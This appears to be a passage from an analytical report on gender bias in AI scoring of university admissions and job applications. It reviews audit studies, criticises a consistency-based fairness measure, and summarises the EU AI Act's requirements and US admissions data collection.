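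The two models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among these 14,305 applicants, about 4.4% got in when staff saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The difference was 0.02 points for women and 0.57 for men, and neither was statistically significant.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions. The data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But at an admission rate of 4%, an increase of one point would mean a quarter more admissions, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that many applicants would care about.

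Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, which the researchers treat as evidence that the scores matter to decisions. But the models were built to predict those decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if no one had looked at the scores. The experiment cannot show whether staff ignored the scores or used them but disregarded small differences.

The researchers state that their results do not show whether the models are fair. Both models learned from the same university's decisions, so they could share a bias that switching between them would not reveal. Under both models, women averaged 6.7 on the ten-point scale and men 4.9. The scores alone do not show whether the university favored women in the past, perhaps because they were only 30% of applicants, or whether the women who applied were stronger candidates. Removing personal details may not help. Earlier research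 at the university found that leaving race out of a ranking model made the top group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic record.

Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that an AI system would score application essays alongside one human reader, instead of the two people who had previously read each essay. A second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, and admissions staff make all final decisions. This check should catch large errors on individual essays. But, as at St George's, agreement between a program and human readers doesn't show that the scores are fair, since both may share a bias.

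### Changing only the name

Language models make it much easier for an auditor to submit the same application twice, changing only the name or stated gender, and compare the scores. A program can run this test thousands of times, whereas the person who retyped one applicant's details at St George's ran it once.

Most published audits of this kind concern job applications, and their results conflict.

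| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | 22 models choosing between two CVs | Preferred female names |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Several open models, 332,044 job ads | Most preferred men, especially for better-paid jobs |
| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa | One model, over 14,000 invented Mexican CVs | Depended on the occupation |

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models a job description and asked them to choose between two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and repeated the test. All 22 models chose the female name more often, and most also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. When the models rated CVs one at a time, the preference for women nearly disappeared.

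Comparing candidates in pairs makes a small bias easy to see, because even a slight preference can decide the choice when two candidates are nearly equal. A university that scores applications one at a time may find a much smaller gap, although a small gap can still affect people close to a cut-off.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a preference in the other direction when they asked mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Women did worse in occupations where most workers are men and better in those associated with women. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) saw a similar pattern when they changed only the name and stated gender on invented CVs. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women.

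An audit described in Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and found that models rated women and people of color above white men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), which covers a study of five leading models, stresses that gender and racial bias interact. A test that compares all women with all men could therefore miss a penalty that affects only one racial group.

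The results vary so much between models and tasks that an audit of one model is a poor guide to another. A university would need to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions and forms, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

### When the average gap is zero

An experiment published in *PNAS* in November 2026 shows how a bias can exist without showing up in an average. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries. Across all occupations, the average gap in scores between women and men was close to zero.

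Applicants tended to fare worse in occupations where most workers are of the other gender. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, gives the size of these effects. In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7%. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female applicant was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Suggested pay differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

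Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, suggests in these reactions that earlier audits may have disagreed because opposite effects canceled out. This could explain some of the disagreement, since each audit covered a different mix of jobs, but it does not fit Rozado's results, where models preferred women's names across a wide range of professions. Differences between models and in how they were prompted probably matter too.

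Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect on the bias, and telling them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. A university that used either instruction could easily believe it had removed the bias when it had left it in place or created a larger one in the other direction.

Bias also entered when the résumés were written. The models that wrote them evidently described women and men differently, because a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the text 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to gender. An audit that changes only the name would miss this, because it keeps the rest of the text fixed. The same problem could affect applicants who use a language model to draft their essays, and hiding their names from the scorer would not fix it.

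The most useful lesson for universities is to test each field of study separately. If language models show the same bias for degree programs as for occupations, they may score women lower in engineering and men lower in nursing while showing no gap overall. The pymetrics models similarly passed when auditors pooled all positions. The effect could be smaller in admissions, since few fields of study have as low a share of women as the most segregated jobs. It could also be absent, because essays about wanting to study a subject differ from résumés that list work experience.

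A university can test a model for gender gaps in each program separately by scoring the same application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's. This is easier than using admission records because differences between applicants don't affect the comparison, so even a program with few female applicants can run a useful test. The 35,280 résumés, divided among 98 occupations and six models, average only 60 for each combination of occupation and model, which is too few to measure a small gap between different people.

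### Whether consistency makes a model fair

Supporters of automated scoring often argue that people are inconsistent, since an applicant's chances may depend on who reads the file and when. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness And Performance In Harmony*, tried to measure this with 870 applicant profiles from a university's 2024 admissions. They used the formula

consistency = 1 − average of |decision for an applicant − average decision for the five most similar applicants|

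where admission counts as 1 and rejection as 0. If an applicant got in and two of the five most similar applicants did too, the difference for that applicant is |1 − 0.4| = 0.6. The average over all applicants, subtracted from 1, gives the consistency score.

University staff scored 0.56 for their recommendations and 0.60 for final offers. Two models trained on the profiles scored between 0.75 and 0.81. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can treat similar applicants more fairly than people do.

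The measure cannot support that conclusion, because it depends heavily on how many people get in. If a university admits a share p of applicants by lottery, its expected consistency is

1 − 2p(1 − p)

If applicants are admitted purely by chance, the score is 0.50 when half are admitted and just over 0.90 when 5% are. The second figure is higher than either model's score. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect score of 1.

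The comparison also favors the models. The researchers identified similar applicants by using a language model called BERT to convert each profile's text into a list of numbers. The two models made their predictions from the same kind of numbers, so they were likely to make similar predictions for applicants with similar numbers. Staff may have noticed real differences that the numbers captured poorly, such as how convincing an essay was, and the formula counts decisions based on those differences as inconsistent.

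A model can be both consistent and biased. If it deducts the same number of points from every woman, it still treats similar women alike. If the profiles reveal gender, a woman's closest matches may be mostly other women, in which case the deduction will hardly affect the consistency score.

Liu and colleagues also removed words such as "she" and "daughter" from the profiles and found that the models predicted offers as well as before, or slightly better. They tested this on about 87 applicants, so the largest improvement, 3.4 percentage points, is a difference of three applicants. Their "discrimination score" is the change in overall accuracy after removing the words. It does not compare results for women and men, so it is not evidence that the models treated both equally.

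Consistency has some value, because two applicants with the same record should not get different results just because one reader was tired. But results from a consistent model can still depend on chance. In the experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, each model would give an applicant the same score every time, yet the two models disagreed on nearly three quarters of applicants. If a university relied on one of them, an applicant's result could depend on which years of data its staff had happened to use for training.

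### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they determine admission to education at any level or assign people to particular institutions. The duties for such systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

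Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or the university if it builds its own. The provider must examine the system's training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. The provider must also manage risks, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it.

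The Act does not specify which statistical definition of fairness to use or set a threshold like the four-fifths rule. A provider could report a low ABROCA for a system that admits far fewer women than men, or equal selection rates for one that is poorly calibrated. It could also report only an average across all programs.

The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It therefore probably does not cover an ordinary composite score, or the programs at St George's and Tokyo Medical University, where people had written the penalties. Discrimination law would still apply to such programs, but the Act would not require anyone to examine them for bias.

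The rules may apply even if a university describes a score as only an aid to reviewers. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's abilities. A European university that showed its staff predictions like those in the American experiment would probably have to comply.

Nielsen and colleagues think that logistic regression could meet the transparency requirements, because anyone can see how much each input contributes. They doubt that a transformer could, since current methods for explaining its predictions are unreliable. In their data, the more complex model raised the AUC by only 1.1 percentage points, so a university would give up little accuracy by using the simpler one.

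Human oversight is hard to arrange in admissions because places are limited. A member of staff who overrides one applicant's low prediction may push out another, who has no chance to object. People also don't always correct a model's bias. Lee, Alvero and colleagues cite a study of child welfare in Pennsylvania, where staff reduced the racial gap in decisions compared with following the algorithm alone. But in Kentucky, judges who departed from an algorithm's bail recommendations were harsher toward black defendants than toward comparable white defendants.

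### Admissions data in the United States

American colleges have long reported to the federal government how many women and men apply, get in and enroll. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect more detailed figures by race and sex, mainly to check whether colleges still consider race after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2023. The department drew up a survey, ACTS, to collect these figures alongside measures such as grades and test scores.

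Data of this kind would let researchers compare selection rates for women and men with similar academic records. But they would leave out essays, recommendations and much else that selective colleges consider. If a college reports one figure for all its undergraduates, the comparison could also mislead by pooling departments, as Berkeley's original figures did. To find out whether a model caused a gap, researchers would need the scores that staff saw and a record of which applications had a score.
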